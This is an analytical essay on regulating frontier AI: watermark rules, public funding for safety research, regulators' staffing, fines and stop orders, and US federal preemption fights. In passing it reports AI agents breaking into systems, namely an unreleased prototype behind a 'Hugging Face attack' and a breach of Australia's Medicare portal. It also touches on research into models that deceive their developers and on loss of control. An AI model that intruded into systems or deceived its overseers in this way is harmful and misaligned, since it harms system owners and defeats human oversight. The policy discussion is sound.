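A small company with an app may lack the staff or knowledge to build a watermark. The European code lets it rely on marks that the model's developer adds, and on the developer's detector and test results. Signatories with fewer than a million monthly users may also charge for very large numbers of checks if running the detector is expensive. This works well for a firm that rents a model from OpenAI or Google, but a firm that runs an open-weight model without a built-in mark has to find one itself, and the guidelines state that cost alone is no excuse. California exempts systems with a million monthly users or fewer, which is easier for start-ups but also means that a small deepfake app has no duty to mark anything.

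The complaint about trivial edits has a precedent. In 2024 Meta put "Made with AI" labels on photographs whose metadata recorded the use of AI editing tools. Photographers protested that they had only retouched real pictures, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". If everything were labelled, people would also learn to ignore the labels. The European exemption for standard editing and India's for routine, good-faith changes such as colour correction should prevent the worst cases. Removing a stranger from a holiday photograph falls between routine editing and generating an image, and the "modified" icon describes it more accurately than a general AI label or no label.

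### People who ignore the rules

Fraudsters won't label their own deepfakes, which is a strong objection to relying on the person who posts the content. It is a weaker objection to making companies mark the content, because a fraudster who uses a mainstream app gets a marked file automatically. Fraudsters can still avoid the mark by using open-weight models. The European guidelines don't exempt open-source systems, but an authority has to locate a provider before it can impose a fine.

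China has published the clearest enforcement figures. In February 2026 its internet regulator reported that it had penalised more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. This suggests that a government can enforce a labelling rule on a large scale if it controls the platforms, but the figures don't include the share of unlabelled content the regulator found or the number of items it flagged by mistake. The campaign also targeted content the regulator considered harmful, and in a country with heavy censorship, officials can use a missing label as a pretext for deleting a post.

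European enforcement is only beginning. Until 2 December, authorities could act on missing machine-readable marks only for systems put on the market since August, which excluded most popular services. A useful early test would be for an authority to generate a few hundred files with each major system, check them with the provider's own detector, and publish how many had no readable mark.

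## Paying for safety research with public money

Registration, tracking and watermarking all rely on techniques that somebody has to invent and test. Regulators could use model tests that are hard to cheat on, chips with tamper-proof logs, and independent measurements of how often a watermark detector is wrong. Companies will buy some of these, and governments have begun to pay for others, though the amounts are small by the industry's standards.

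### The economic case

The main argument for public money is that the benefits of safety research are shared, so a worthwhile project can go unfunded. Suppose it costs $50 million to develop a reliable way of telling when a model is deceiving its users, and the method is worth $20 million to each of five developers. No single developer would pay for it, although together they would gain $100 million, and the public would benefit too. The argument is strongest for general methods like this one and much weaker for a filter that fits only one company's chatbot, because that company gets most of the benefit.

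Companies may also withhold results that embarrass them. There is good evidence of this in medicine. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues looked up 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the US drug regulator. The companies had published 37 of the 38 trials the regulator considered positive. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished and published 11 in a way that made the drug look effective. AI developers do publish some bad news, such as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack. But outsiders have no list of the studies these developers have started, so they can't calculate how many went unpublished.

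A regulator also needs evidence that doesn't come from the company it regulates. Since developers choose their own tests, an official who doubts a result needs somebody who can repeat the test. Governor Hochul said the stakes were "too high to simply take AI companies at their word", according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), a local news report. The need for independent evidence is a strong reason for a government to have its own testers, but it does little to justify grants for mathematicians, which depend on the argument about shared benefits.

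### Objections to public funding

Companies already pay for safety research, and they have the best-paid researchers, the most chips and the newest models. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Public money is wasted if it pays for something a company was about to do anyway. The institute tries to prevent this in its smaller Challenge Fund by requiring applicants to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" (AI Security Institute, *Grants*).

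But companies can change their minds. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible ten months later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share.

Public work can also be slow. The institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, and the first grants were announced about seven months later. A company that releases a model every three months would have released two in that time. The Challenge Fund can take a project from first application to kick-off in about three months if every stage goes to plan. Delays harm a test of one particular model far more than a mathematical proof that will apply to many models.

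A harder objection is that safety research can make AI more capable. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems follow people's wishes. The same technique later helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how a developer might divide its computing power. In the model, a developer loses little by committing to a fixed safety share before knowing how well the research will work, unless the research also advances capabilities.

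Safety research can also make models more capable. Funders can reduce this problem by favouring tests and monitoring over methods that make models more useful, but they can't avoid it entirely, because customers will give more work to an agent that reliably does what they ask. It makes sense for funders to ask whether a project improves safety much more than capabilities.

### What governments have committed

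| Programme | Sum | Period | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | Each financial year | Staff, testing, in-house research and some grants |
| UK Alignment Project | Over £27 million | First round, reported in March 2026 | Over 60 outside projects |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million | 2024 fiscal year, under its earlier name | Tests and standards |
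| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | The institute and outside research |
| EU AI Office | About €9 million | Contracts offered in 2025 | Outside help with assessing risks from general-purpose models |
| US National Science Foundation | $10.9 million | Grants announced in November 2023 | University research on safe learning systems, partly with donors' money |
| New York's research centre | $55 million | Announced in January 2026 | Start-up funding, of which donors gave $30 million |

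Adding these figures together would be misleading because some cover a whole organisation and others only grants, and they span periods of one to five years. The table also leaves out safety projects inside general research programmes, which account for much of what the EU and national science funders do.

Even the British figures overlap. The AI Security Institute's *About* is the source for the £66 million a year. Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* reports £240 million for the institute as it becomes an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. If the £240 million covers four years, it comes to £60 million a year and is probably mostly the same money as the £66 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £120 million in October, which it explicitly describes as additional.

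The Alignment Project began with "over £15 million", according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025), and grew as more partners joined. The institute's *The Alignment Project* lists Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic among them. If all of OpenAI's contribution went into the first round, it paid for about a fifth of the grants. The £27 million is therefore not all public spending.

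The same Treasury announcement includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, because they usually charge more for using a model than it costs to run. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, which could limit the harm from a misused model but won't show whether developers can control their models.

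Philanthropists fund safety research on a similar scale to the government grant schemes. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million on a single call for technical safety research, compared with about $36 million at October 2026 exchange rates for the first round of the Alignment Project. The leading developers probably spend more than either, but they don't publish comparable safety budgets.

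### New York's centre

New York announced its centre in January 2026 as a research institution at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). The state's $25 million is a capital investment, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). Capital money normally pays for buildings and equipment, not salaries. A group led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg, gave the other $30 million.

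By the launch in November, the plan had become a statewide network. More than 80 scientists will take part from their own institutions, and senior academics from Cornell Tech and Columbia will direct the centre for now. The scientists will develop tests and standards for advanced models, and work on chip security, ways to understand what happens inside a model, and mathematical proofs that a system behaves as intended. They will also help the state office that keeps the register of developers. The centre's remit also includes using AI in medicine and infrastructure, so not all of its budget will go to safety.

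Divided equally among 80 scientists over five years, the donors' $30 million is $75,000 each a year, barely enough to pay one junior researcher. The state has also promised operating support, and the scientists can use Empire AI, a $500 million public-private computing project. The amount of operating support will therefore largely determine whether the centre adds new research or only relabels work that the 80 were already doing. The number of people it has hired by the end of 2027 would be a useful early check.

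Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, or about $55 million every 39 minutes. Most of the $740 billion is for data centres and equipment, much of which will serve customers rather than research. A fair comparison would use what the companies spend on developing new models, but they don't report that consistently.

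Some Binghamton students thought the university had better uses for money, such as campus dining, according to the student newspaper Pipe Dream. The donors gave their $30 million specifically for the centre, so the university could not simply have spent it on dining.

### A third of the research budget

Bengio and colleagues made the most ambitious spending proposal. They wanted large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. They described a one-third share as "comparable" to the funding for capabilities, though capabilities would still get twice as much if they received the rest.

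Gan's model gives a rough idea of what this would mean for a developer. In its starting scenario, 50% of computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. These are assumptions and do not describe a real company. Safety therefore gets 5 of the 55 points that go to research, or 9%. To reach a third, it would need 18.3 points, leaving 36.7 for capabilities if customers kept their share. Gan assumes that the pace of research varies with the square root of the computing power it gets:

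√(36.7 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.86

Capability research would be about 14% slower at any given level of ability. This would put a company in a race at a disadvantage, but the slowdown is much smaller than the cut in its computing power because research has diminishing returns in the model.

The proposal would also be a large change for public funders. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to the government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. A third of that would be about £133 million a year, twice the AI Security Institute's regular budget. The US National Science Foundation was spending more than $700 million a year on AI when it announced its $10.9 million of safety grants. Both funders support relevant work under other headings, so these figures don't show the full share they spend on safety.

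The main difficulty is deciding what counts as safety research. Bengio and colleagues' broad list includes making models honest, understandable and reliable in new situations, reducing bias, testing for dangerous abilities, and defending society against misuse. The Alignment Project is much narrower. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, it looks for ways to stop an AI system from carrying out dangerous actions, or to design one that doesn't attempt them.

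Suppose a company spends $1 billion on AI research. It spends $80 million on keeping models under control, $150 million on making them reliable, $120 million on reducing bias and detecting misuse, and the rest on new abilities. Its safety share is 8% by the narrow definition and 35% by the broad one. Under the broad definition, the company could meet the target without doing anything new, partly by counting reliability work it needed to sell its products. A public funder could also confuse making AI safe with using AI to make other things safe. For example, British researchers have built an AI system that finds faults on railways, which makes trains safer but doesn't show whether people can control advanced AI.

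An accountant can confirm that a company spent the money, but not that the work was about safety. Tax authorities already face this problem when companies claim tax relief for research. Britain's tax authority estimated that about 17% of its spending on this relief in 2020–21 went to wrong or fraudulent claims. To check compliance with a safety requirement, scientists would need to review a random sample of projects, with access to the researchers and their computing records.

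Governments would do better to start by requiring large developers to publish their spending in a few fixed categories, with reliability and content filtering listed separately from research on control. Outsiders could then apply whichever definition of safety research they preferred. Requiring companies to devote a set share of their spending to it before anyone has these figures would mostly encourage them to relabel existing work.

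### Choosing how to pay

An in-house laboratory suits urgent or secret work, such as testing whether an unreleased model can help someone make a biological weapon. A government can't sensibly send that work to many universities. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff for this kind of work. But a single laboratory may settle on the wrong approach, and its staff may find it awkward to criticise their own government.

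Open grants are better for problems that nobody knows how to solve, because many teams can try different ideas. The Alignment Project received over 800 applications from 42 countries, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026). It funded about one in 13, with an average grant of around £450,000. Even if only a tenth of the rejected projects deserved a grant of that size, funding them would have cost another £33 million.

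*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that the institute should not become a research funder, because it must avoid overstretching its technical staff. The institute already funds research, and its experts advise the researchers it funds. If each of 60 projects took half a day of the experts' time a week, the total would equal about six full-time staff. That seems manageable, although a research council could still take over the paperwork.

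Prizes work well when success is hard to achieve but easy to check. The NeurIPS competition to remove watermarks, for example, attracted hundreds of teams for very little money. They work badly for a goal such as "make AI honest", because entrants would compete to pass the judges' test rather than to make AI honest. Bengio and colleagues also suggested advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if someone develops one that meets its specification. This might suit a tamper-proof log for AI chips, which would have few buyers until a law required it.

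Computing time helps academics who lack their own chips. The Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to DIGIT, a technology news site unrelated to the New York office of the same name. At $2 per chip-hour, the credits would buy about 3.4 million hours, less than half of what a training run at the European threshold needs. Divided among 60 projects, they would give each about 77 chips for a month. That is enough for many experiments on small models, but not for studying effects that appear only in the largest ones.

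Publicly funded safety researchers need access to companies' closed models to answer some questions. Ordinary customer access is enough to test how a model behaves, but not to study its weights. Open-weight models are a good substitute when a method works on many models, though the best of them are some months behind the best closed models. A government could make access a condition of its own contracts, for example by buying AI services only from developers that let approved researchers study their models.

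A levy on developers could pay for any of these. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has raised the idea of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. A levy of 0.01% on the four companies' planned capital spending would raise $74 million a year, more than the starting budget of New York's centre. Revenue would grow with the industry, and the government could collect the levy using invoices that companies already keep. But the companies would want a say in how the government spent the money, and legislators might divert it to other purposes. An independent board with a fixed term would help with both problems.

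### Staff, access and elections

Low government salaries make it persistently hard to recruit and keep researchers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the AI Security Institute with bringing top technical talent into government even though it pays less than the private sector. The gap can be very large. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed his description, and Altman had reason to exaggerate. A single bonus of that size would exceed the institute's yearly budget of about $89 million. Public bodies can offer interesting work and some influence over policy. That seems to be enough for some good researchers, but it is unlikely to keep all of them.

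More money can't quickly increase the number of researchers able to train newcomers. If 100 experienced researchers each supervise five doctoral students for five years, about 100 students will finish each year, however large the budget is. The low share of AI papers about safety suggests that suitable supervisors were scarce in 2023. In Gan's model, spending early is better because knowledge gained now reduces every later risk. But if supervisors are scarce, a funder that spent a huge sum in one year would probably pay for weak projects. It could instead use the early money for computing, shared software and short retraining courses for experts from other fields while the number of supervisors grew.

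The UK institute's access to new models is more fragile than its funding. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute because it wanted to make sure the systems were secure before sharing them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing.

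The US administration had reversed its decision by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The 17-day interruption did not affect the institute's budget, but Britain had no legal power to make the companies hand over a model. Researchers who depend on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to criticise it. Publishing their access agreements would at least let readers take this into account.

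Elections can change how much public money goes to safety research and what it is meant to achieve. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, seven months after a change of government. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A new name need not mean less safety research, and the British institute has received more money since. But the Trump administration also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by more than half. Congress kept most of the money, but a student deciding whether to start a five-year doctorate could not have known that it would.

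Funding can be unreliable within a programme too. The UK institute had expected to reopen applications to the Alignment Project in summer 2026, but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It still plans further academic grants. Spending the same total in smaller, regular rounds would make hiring easier for universities.

Governments also have few good ways to measure success. Counting papers rewards researchers for writing more of them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point to dozens of vulnerabilities that the UK institute has found in models. That count is more useful, but it could rise because the testers improved or because the models got worse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also note that several other countries' institutes use Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, which is better evidence because those institutes could have chosen other software.

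The institute pays Challenge Fund grants monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. This protects taxpayers from projects that never start, but it favours predictable work and organisations with savings. The institute could easily ask each applicant which decision by a developer or regulator the research could change. Two years after each project ended, it could check whether anyone had used the result, and publish the answer for every grant. Many good projects, especially in mathematics, would still not have been used by then. But if nobody had used the results of any of 60 projects, the institute would have good reason to change how it selects them.

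## Giving the regulator staff, powers and jurisdiction

Every measure described so far depends on officials who can read what developers send them, notice what is missing and act on it. New York is still hiring those officials. Governor Hochul announced the first full-time employee of DIGIT, the state's AI office, on 21 September 2026, just over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. The new deputy director, Marc Gilman, used to run compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

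A small office can read the documents companies send, but investigations need far more staff. Suppose ten companies register, and each sends one safety framework, four summaries of internal use and four model reports a year. Reading these 90 documents at three days each would take 270 working days, a little more than one person works in a year. If five people spent three months going through one company's training logs, that investigation alone would take about 300 working days.

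### Where governments have put the work

| Body | Parent | Staff and money | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT, New York | Department of Financial Services | First full-time hire in September 2026; large developers pay the costs | Keeps the register, receives reports, makes rules, fines companies that don't file |
| Office of Emergency Services, California | The governor | State budget | Receives reports |
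| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), United States | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Up to $10 million in the 2024 fiscal year | None; tests models by agreement |
| AI Office, European Union | European Commission | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Demands information, evaluates models; the Commission can order changes, recall models and impose fines |
| Planned regulator, Australia | To be settled in legislation | A$29.9 million for the safety institute it will work with | Would enforce safety standards with "significant penalties" |

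New York chose a financial regulator that has some relevant experience. Since 2017, the department has required banks and insurers to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, the same deadline that the RAISE Act sets for AI incidents. It has also punished technology companies, including the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which it fined $50 million in 2023. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the department's authority now extends to large AI developers outside finance. But a bank examiner's training is of little use in judging whether a model has deceived its developer, and a banking crisis would compete with AI for the department's attention.

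DIGIT also has much weaker powers over AI developers than the department has over banks. It can fine a company for failing to file its disclosure statement or pay its share of the costs, but only the attorney general can sue a company for failing to report an incident or follow its safety framework. Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for this work on 17 November and was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes. DIGIT receives the reports before the attorney general's lawyers do, so the arrangement will work only if it passes on its suspicions quickly.

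California's emergency office staffs a warning centre day and night, which suits reports of imminent danger. It can alert police, hospitals and power companies during an incident. But it has little power to make rules about what companies must report, and it can't punish them, because enforcement again belongs to the attorney general.

CAISI has technical staff and close contact with the leading developers, who let it test their models partly because it cannot punish them. If it also imposed fines, company lawyers would want to check every conversation with its testers. CAISI is also easy to change, because the Commerce Department created it without a statute. The Great American AI Act, a draft House bill from June 2026, would have written CAISI into law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

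The EU's AI Office has the widest powers and supervises the most capable models for all 27 member states, so developers don't face 27 separate investigations. But it is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, so an official with a good technical case against an American company could still have to wait for a political decision.

Australia plans to divide the work among three bodies. An Office of AI in the prime minister's department coordinates the design of standards, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). A separate safety institute carries out technical assessments, and the regulator that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 10 November would enforce the rules. This lets the institute keep a working relationship with companies while the regulator issues the penalties. However, each body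 may assume that another is following up a warning.

The Australian government has listed six duties for developers, including independent evaluations and rapid incident reports, but has not given penalty amounts or a date for the bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

### What a fine costs a large developer

Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in its November 2026 securities filing. That is about $185 million a day, or $1 million about every eight minutes.

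| Penalty | Maximum | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| New York, failure to register | $1,000 a day | Half a second of each day |
| California, any violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York, second or later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, most violations | $1 million a day | 8 minutes of each day |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million a day | 78 minutes of each day |
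| EU, general-purpose models | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | 11 days, at the previous year's rate |

A fine deters a company if its expected cost exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5%, or about $9.2 million a day. If the company skipped a required assessment to release the model ten days early, it would gain about $92 million in revenue. A $1 million fine would not deter this, even if the company were certain to pay it, and a fine of $1 million a day would total only $10 million.

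The maximum European fine is much larger, but it is based on revenue in the previous financial year, which can be far below current revenue when a company grows this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, according to the same filing. If revenue for the whole year was four times that, the maximum fine in 2026 would be about $168 million, less than one day of current revenue. The fine would outweigh the $92 million gain only if the chance of a full fine were above 55%. Calculated on current revenue, the maximum would be about $2 billion, and a 5% chance would be enough. Changing the law to let the Commission use revenue from the latest four quarters would largely solve this problem.

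The size of a fine also depends on how officials count violations. In California, a company might owe $1 million for failing to report one incident and $100 million for 100 separate failures. Neither state's penalties apply to every frontier developer. New York's apply only to the large ones, according to the law firm Davis Polk, so a developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents but faces no fine under the act if it doesn't. Davis Polk adds that private citizens can't sue under the act.

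These calculations leave out bad publicity, lost contracts and the cost of a long lawsuit, any of which could worry a company more than the fine. But a legislator who wants the penalty itself to deter a large developer should tie it to the company's current turnover or to what it gained from the violation.

Australia is considering criminal penalties for egregious non-compliance. A government review of OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal recommended this, and Prime Minister Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). EconoTimes reported that the review also raised the possibility of a "failure to prevent" offence. Under Australia's existing offence of this kind for foreign bribery, a company is guilty if its associate pays a bribe, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent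 it. A similar offence would suit AI agents because prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended a break-in.

### Orders to correct or stop

Orders let a regulator change what a company does next, rather than only fine it for what it has already done. The European Commission can order a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also accept a developer's own promises and make them binding. This range is useful because most failures call for something less drastic than a shutdown, such as better monitoring.

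Neither New York's nor California's act lets the agency halt a model. The FRONTIER Act's July text would give that power to the US commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes the procedure:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding and normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for this, the order can take effect at once.
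2. The provisional order expires after 45 days.
3. A final order needs a full written finding and lasts up to 90 days. Renewing it requires a new finding.
4. The developer can request a fast hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

Such an order would cost a company far more than any fine in the table. If a suspended model brought in half of Anthropic's revenue, a 45-day suspension would cost the company up to $4.2 billion, minus whatever customers spent on its other models instead. A mistaken order would also harm hospitals and businesses that relied on the model, so the time limits and the hearing are reasonable. But because the order would be so costly, officials might hesitate to issue it until it was too late. A narrower order, such as one to turn off a model's internet access while customers kept using it for other work, would be easier to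 issue. The bill's power to "restrict" a model might allow this, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk.

Including internal use is a strength, because a power to block releases would not have covered the unreleased prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. Two other proposals focus on release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would ban deployment unless a developer took part in an Energy Department testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day, according to the security company ObjectSecurity.

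No order would have prevented that attack, though, unless officials had known about the agents in time.

### What agencies have done so far

The enforcement record by early December 2026 is short and consists mainly of requests for information. The EU's AI Office sent its requests in August, when it had only just gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI, so its short record is poor evidence that it is unwilling to act.

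California Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI went further than anything the five bodies in the table had done. He already had a large legal department and powers to investigate companies, whereas a new office has to hire people and write procedures before it can do much.

New York can't enforce the RAISE Act until January, but its attorney general has already advertised a portal for technology workers to report dangerous AI development. A useful test of both states in 2027 will be how many investigations begin with a company's own report and how many with a journalist or a victim.

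### The contest between Washington and the states

The states may lose some of these powers before using them. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act eight days later.

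The order created a task force in the Justice Department to bring these challenges. In early 2026 the consulting firm ML Strategies found no public sign that the task force had acted against a state. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court to block one. It could argue that a state burdens trade across the country when it regulates a model used nationwide. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California rule on the treatment of pigs even though most of the pork it covered came from other states.

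Congress has a surer method in preemption, where a federal law displaces state law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's June draft would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the draft turned the "current floor on state AI legislation" into a "federal ceiling", ArcaMax reported.

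The two representatives introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. It would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still apply their general laws, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. The Office of Rep. Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive.

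Trahan published revisions to the July wording in November. On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined an alternative, the SAFE AI Act, which would let states adopt stronger rules. They were still asking experts for advice on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

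| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Senate draft, as reported in September | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Bill | Negotiations, with no published text | Outline for a future bill |
| Stronger state laws | Barred on three subjects | Overridden | Allowed |
| Power to stop a model | Development, release or internal use | Release | Emergency authority over dangerous models |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits; continuous review of the largest developers | Government role still in dispute | Outside review |

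Any bill that hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats will control the next one, according to EconoTimes. Democratic control probably helps supporters of state laws, but Trahan is a Democrat too, so the outcome is still uncertain.

### One national rule or a federal minimum

Supporters of one national rule argue that a company trains one model for the whole country and can't reasonably build 50 versions. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulation. A White House official told Spangler that the "most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". This is a fair democratic point, since people in Texas can't vote for California's legislature.

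The patchwork is still small, however, because the three state laws are alike. Even where they differ, as on reporting deadlines, a company that meets New York's also meets California's. The argument would be much stronger if states required different safeguards inside the model, because a company might then have to satisfy all of them at once.

Supporters of a federal minimum want Congress to set basic duties and let states add to them. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards. They also wanted the government, not the companies, to set the safety rules.

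The FRONTIER Act is stronger than the state laws on incident reporting. According to its official summary, theft of model weights and loss of control count as incidents even if nobody has been hurt. The better argument for a federal minimum is that Congress may choose the wrong threshold and then take years to correct it. California legislators are already considering a threshold of 10^25 operations in SB 27, and a federal law with the July clause could prevent them from applying it to reports and audits.

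A sensible compromise would be a single federal rule for safeguards that change the model and a federal minimum for reports, since sending a report twice takes little extra work. In New York, DIGIT's parent department can avoid even that duplication by accepting a federal incident report in place of the state's if the federal standard is at least as strict. Under the FRONTIER Act, states would lose their own rules, but their attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and enforce the law.

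The July text gives federal officials 180 days to write several of the main rules. If the state laws stopped applying when the president signed the bill, developers might have no detailed standards to follow for half a year or more. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state duties in place until the matching federal rules took effect.

### Secrecy and sharing

New York's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as Bot Mutiny reported. The exemption protects companies' secrets and stops attackers from learning about unfixed weaknesses, but it also prevents journalists from using records requests to check whether officials ignored a warning. The state could release each report, with sensitive details removed, once the weakness is fixed.

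The department may pass incident reports and summaries of internal risk to other government bodies, according to Davis Polk. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. A state with no AI law could then learn about a danger to its hospitals or power grid. Access to this platform is an advantage of housing DIGIT in a financial department, since a new agency would have had to build its own system.

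Wider sharing increases the risk of a leak. Suppose 20 agencies hold every report and each has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year. The probability of at least one is:

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

Agencies are also subject to different public records laws, so a document that New York keeps secret might be available on request elsewhere. New York could reduce both problems by sending most states a short warning and giving full reports only to agencies that need them and have agreed to protect them.

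The platform would not have helped Australia, which learned of the Medicare breach 84 days late. Governments would need separate agreements to warn one another. They could start by promising to notify a foreign government within a day of learning that an AI agent had entered that government's systems.

### Staff who move between regulators and companies

Regulators need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for developers. Gilman came to New York from an AI security company. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, joined Anthropic after leaving in 2025. Hiring from industry brings in knowledge that a government could not easily teach, but an official who hopes for a job at a company may regulate it less strictly.

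New York already bars former state employees from appearing before their old agency for two years, but they can still join a developer and work on other things. A longer ban would offer more protection but would probably discourage good applicants, especially since the job pays much less than industry. DIGIT could instead publish how many of its staff leave for companies it oversees, and keep anyone negotiating for such a job away from that company's files.

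Outside auditors have a similar conflict of interest. Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would hire an independent verification organisation from a list of government-licensed firms. The verifier would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary, even though the developer was paying it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities issued by the banks that paid them. The bill would require yearly reports to Congress on the verifiers' independence. Having the government assign the verifier, with the developer still paying, would address the conflict more directly.

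### Developers beyond national reach

Australia's rules would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). A smaller country can influence companies that have customers there. If Australia provided 2% of Anthropic's revenue, that share would be worth about $1.3 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. The company would probably accept an inspection rather than lose that revenue. It might leave if the rules were very expensive, or release new models there months later than elsewhere.

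As with registration, this influence doesn't reach a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights and has no customers in the country. But the regulator can ask the safety institute to download the model, test it and warn local businesses without the developer's cooperation. For an unreleased model in a foreign data centre, the regulator would need help from the government there.
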